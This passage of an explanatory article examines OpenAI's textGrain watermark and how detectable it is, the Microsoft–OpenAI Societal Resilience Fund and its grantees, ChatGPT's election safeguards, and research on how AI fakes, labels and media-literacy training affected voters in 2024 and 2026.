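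In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) attribute part of this weakness to the design. They compared textGrain mathematically with an older method, the Gumbel-max watermark, in which the key fully determines each word. Their analysis covers texts of n tokens, as n grows very large. The share of tokens that still carry the watermark after editing shrinks in proportion to 1/n^p, and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks in proportion to 1/n^q. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text.

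Researchers have proved that a detector can reliably find Gumbel-max when 2p + q is below 1, but OpenAI's textGrain only when 2p + 2q is below 1. Predictable text, measured by q, therefore counts twice as heavily against textGrain. For example, if p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, the sum is 0.8 for Gumbel-max, which remains detectable, and 1.2 for textGrain, which doesn't. Some edited texts would therefore be traceable with the older Gumbel-max method but not with textGrain, although the theorem can't give a detection rate for a particular essay.

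OpenAI's textGrain sacrifices some detectability to keep some of the usual variety in answers, whereas Gumbel-max tends to give the same answer every time someone enters the same prompt. OpenAI gives this variety as a reason for developing its own method. But Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a simple watermark that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable in cases where textGrain fails. They traced textGrain's loss of detectability to its use of a fixed number of probability sets. Using more sets for longer texts could help, but OpenAI would also need a better detector to benefit fully, and the researchers proposed one.

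For now, few people can check a text for the watermark. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, but OpenAI hasn't released it to the public because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. That caution is understandable after OpenAI's experience with the 2023 classifier, but it means teachers can't use the tool.

OpenAI has also limited where it marks text. It planned to add textGrain to ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks of the announcement, while API customers anywhere can turn it on. It told users starting with one region would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Anthropic chose to watermark text from its newer models worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A student's unedited ChatGPT essay may therefore carry a detectable pattern if it was written in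 Paris but not if it was written in New York.

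## What did the Societal Resilience Fund pay for, and did it help in elections?

Credentials and detection tools only help people who know about them and understand the results. In May 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Societal Resilience Fund to teach the public about AI. It paid for classes and workshops, but the grantees don't appear to have published evidence that these made people better at recognising deception. Much of the work came too late for the US presidential election that November.

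### Who received the money

Microsoft said the $2 million would support AI education for voters and vulnerable communities, in a year when two billion people would vote. OpenAI described the narrower goal of getting more people to use and understand provenance standards such as C2PA.

The fund partly fulfilled a promise from February 2024, when 27 companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference. The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. The companies' eight commitments included developing safeguards, looking for deceptive content on their platforms and supporting public awareness. Microsoft said the fund followed through on the accord and on its earlier commitments to the White House. The Brennan Center,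 a US law and policy institute, criticised the accord for leaving out AI-generated text.

Microsoft named four grantees:

| Grantee | Grant | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Older Adults Technology Services (OATS), part of AARP, the US organisation for older people | $450,000 | AI training for Americans aged 50 and over |
| C2PA | $500,000 | A public campaign explaining credentials and watermarks |
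| International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy | Not stated | Training for election authorities, civil society and the media |
| Partnership on AI | Not stated | An update to its synthetic media framework, with new case studies |

OATS announced the size of its grant, and *How C2PA Helps Combat Misleading Information* (Ramaswami, 2024) gives the figure for C2PA. That leaves $1.05 million for the other two named grantees and any that Microsoft didn't name.

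A quarter of the fund went to C2PA, which both donors, Microsoft and OpenAI, help to run. Microsoft co-founded it, and OpenAI announced its seat on the steering committee in the same post as the fund. That post listed the other three grantees but not C2PA. The grant fits the fund's purpose, since the standard is open and few people know about it. But the donors had an interest in a campaign that made credentials look useful, and both also sell the kind of AI tools that the fund was meant to teach people about.

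### What the grantees produced

OATS has published the most detailed account, *Empowering Older Adults through Accessible Technology*. It says OATS developed ten classes, wrote a guide to AI for older adults and released two videos. OATS offers several of the classes in Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese as well as English. "AI and Disinformation" and "Is That AI?" deal directly with deceptive content. Other classes teach people to use AI, including two with ChatGPT in their titles.

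Part of the grant introduced potential customers to a donor's software, although a practical class has to use some product, and OATS also taught Google's Gemini, which neither donor sells. Learning to write good ChatGPT prompts also doesn't necessarily make someone better at spotting fake photographs.

OATS assessed participants' knowledge and use of AI at the start and end of the project. These assessments could have shown whether the classes worked, but OATS's account doesn't include the results or the number of people who attended. Senior Planet's *The Year in Review* reports that older adults took part in OATS's classes more than 600,000 times in 2024, but that figure covers classes on every subject.

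International IDEA ran five workshops for election authorities and civil society groups. The first took place in Kuala Lumpur on 18–20 November 2024, about two weeks after the US vote, according to International IDEA's *AI for Electoral Actors*. The second was in Tirana that December, and the series ended in 2025 after workshops in Johannesburg, Panama City and Dakar. The Central Election Commission of Albania's *Microsoft and OpenAI, Training in Tirana on Artificial Intelligence application in elections* (2024) lists participants from nine countries, including Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. The workshops could help these countries with later elections, but they came too late for most of the 2024 votes that Microsoft had cited as the reason for the fund.

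International IDEA's *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?* reports that nearly half of the participants rated their understanding of AI as low, although a third of their organisations already used it in election work. Fewer than one in five said their organisation had an internal ethics or human rights review for new technology. These answers show that the training reached people who needed it, but they don't measure what anyone learned.

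The workshops don't seem to have advertised the donors' products. International IDEA warned election authorities against depending on outside vendors, many of which were offering them privately hosted language models and chatbots. It also reported agreement that authorities should adopt AI only for a concrete purpose.

On 19 November 2024, Partnership on AI (2024) released five case studies, most of them about labelling AI content. Its announcement doesn't mention the fund, but the work closely matches what Microsoft said the grant would support. Microsoft contributed one of the studies. Partnership on AI recommended standard labels, more context than a simple "AI" notice, and better-funded public education.

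C2PA, which received the largest known grant, doesn't appear to have publicly reported what its campaign produced or how many people it reached.

The donors don't appear to have renewed the fund. OpenAI announced a multi-year programme with OATS in *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025), including more training, grants to local groups and an annual survey of AI use. The programme began with a video on using ChatGPT to spot scams, so the emphasis had moved away from elections.

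The Munich accord did little to encourage better evidence. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft were among six companies that had responded to all three requests for progress reports. But the accord had no agreed measures of success and no independent audits, so the review had to rely on the companies' claims. Both companies listed the fund as progress in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. Microsoft also reported training more than 4,700 people in its own sessions, not the fund's.

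### OpenAI's other election measures

OpenAI's other 2024 election measures worked inside ChatGPT, so they didn't depend on voters taking a class or social networks preserving metadata. OpenAI estimated that in the month before the US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. That month, it also directed people with voting questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, in about a million responses. On election day and the day after, it referred people asking about results to news sources such as the Associated Press in around two million responses.

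These numbers are much larger than any the grantees reported, but like the grantees' numbers, they measure activity. Many of the 250,000 requests may have been jokes, and one person could have made dozens. OpenAI didn't say how many similar requests got through, and people could have tried another company's generator. Still, a refusal has a clear advantage over a credential because it prevents the image from being made.

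OpenAI later relaxed this rule. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation that a new image model would allow pictures of public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI argued that this would permit satire, education and political speech. The change meant that more realistic pictures of politicians could circulate outside ChatGPT, and OpenAI had to rely more on its other safeguards.

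By the 2026 midterms, OpenAI had added new restrictions. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT responded to requests for images of election interference with cartoons, so that viewers would be less likely to mistake the images for evidence. OpenAI also banned the use of its products for large-scale campaign messaging.

### How much did AI fakes matter in 2024?

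AI fakes mostly did not disrupt the 2024 elections, despite the fears that the fund and the accord responded to. The fact-checking site PolitiFact concluded that AI had no outsized role in spreading misinformation in the US election, where people still mainly used older methods such as staged or misrepresented pictures. The Brennan Center noted no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election.

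The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which analysed known cases from around the world in 2024. They found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. If they are right, even perfect labelling of AI images would remove only a small part of political misinformation.

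These findings may understate the harm, because a list of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody recognised, and it's very hard to show that one picture or recording changed someone's vote. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary, for example, voters received calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them to stay at home. The Brennan Center argued that such incidents could damage trust in information even if they didn't change an election result.

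The limited effect of AI fakes on the 2024 elections is also poor evidence that OpenAI's measures worked, because fakes made with other companies' tools had little measurable effect either, and many people who wanted to mislead voters didn't need AI.

### What changed by the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million in American campaigns in 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project found 220 such ads in 2026 and thought the total was almost certainly an underestimate, because AI use is hard to detect. The total covers any AI-generated ad, whether or not it misled anyone.

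Some of the ads were hard to classify as true or false. One from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed an AI-generated version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading aloud posts that PolitiFact noted he had written. Other ads invented more, such as one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

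Credentials can do little about ads like these. Someone watching television can't inspect a file's metadata, and viewers may already know which campaign paid for the ad. They need to know that the scene never happened. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes one ad that was labeled "AI-generated", but in small lettering in a corner that viewers could easily miss. No federal rule restricted AI in political messages.

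The spending figures don't show that the ads worked. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that they can backfire on the candidates who use them. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) recounts that Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake ad attacking Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes during New York's 2025 mayoral race, which Mamdani won.

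Voters also had reason not to rely on chatbots to identify fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described Brennan Center tests of popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content.

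Ahmed also described an Iranian operation that OpenAI had stopped. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The deception was in the text, which the Munich accord didn't cover and OpenAI's image credentials couldn't mark.

### Do training and labels improve people's judgement?

Training like that offered by OATS can plausibly help. In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news*, Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock tested a free online course in 2020. The 143 older adults who took it correctly judged 64% of headlines as true or false beforehand and 85% afterwards. A comparison group of 238 people didn't improve significantly. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, so those who took the course may have been more motivated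 to learn. The course taught people to check news stories, which is a different skill from recognising AI-generated pictures.

Simply warning people about deepfakes may make their judgement worse. In two survey experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings didn't help people identify manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to dismiss real ones as fake. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts raised the same concern before the midterms. A politician filmed doing something wrong would benefit from this doubt. An AI class therefore needs to test whether students still believe genuine footage, as well as whether they reject fakes.

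Labels can have a similar side effect. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even if they were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. Labels may affect pictures differently, but the flood photograph with an AI-brightened sky could lose credibility in the same way. Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* also warns that labels disclosing only whether someone used AI can make it harder for people to decide what to trust.

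Missing labels can mislead people too. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed news headlines to 5,271 people and attached warnings to some of the false ones. People who saw these warnings rated the remaining headlines, including false ones, as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The study tested fact-checking warnings, not AI labels, but if a social network labels only a third of its AI images, people could come to trust the unlabelled fakes more in the same way.

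The researchers found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because people no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. Camera credentials could similarly mark real photographs as verified, though the World Privacy Forum's concern about witnesses who omit the metadata would still apply.
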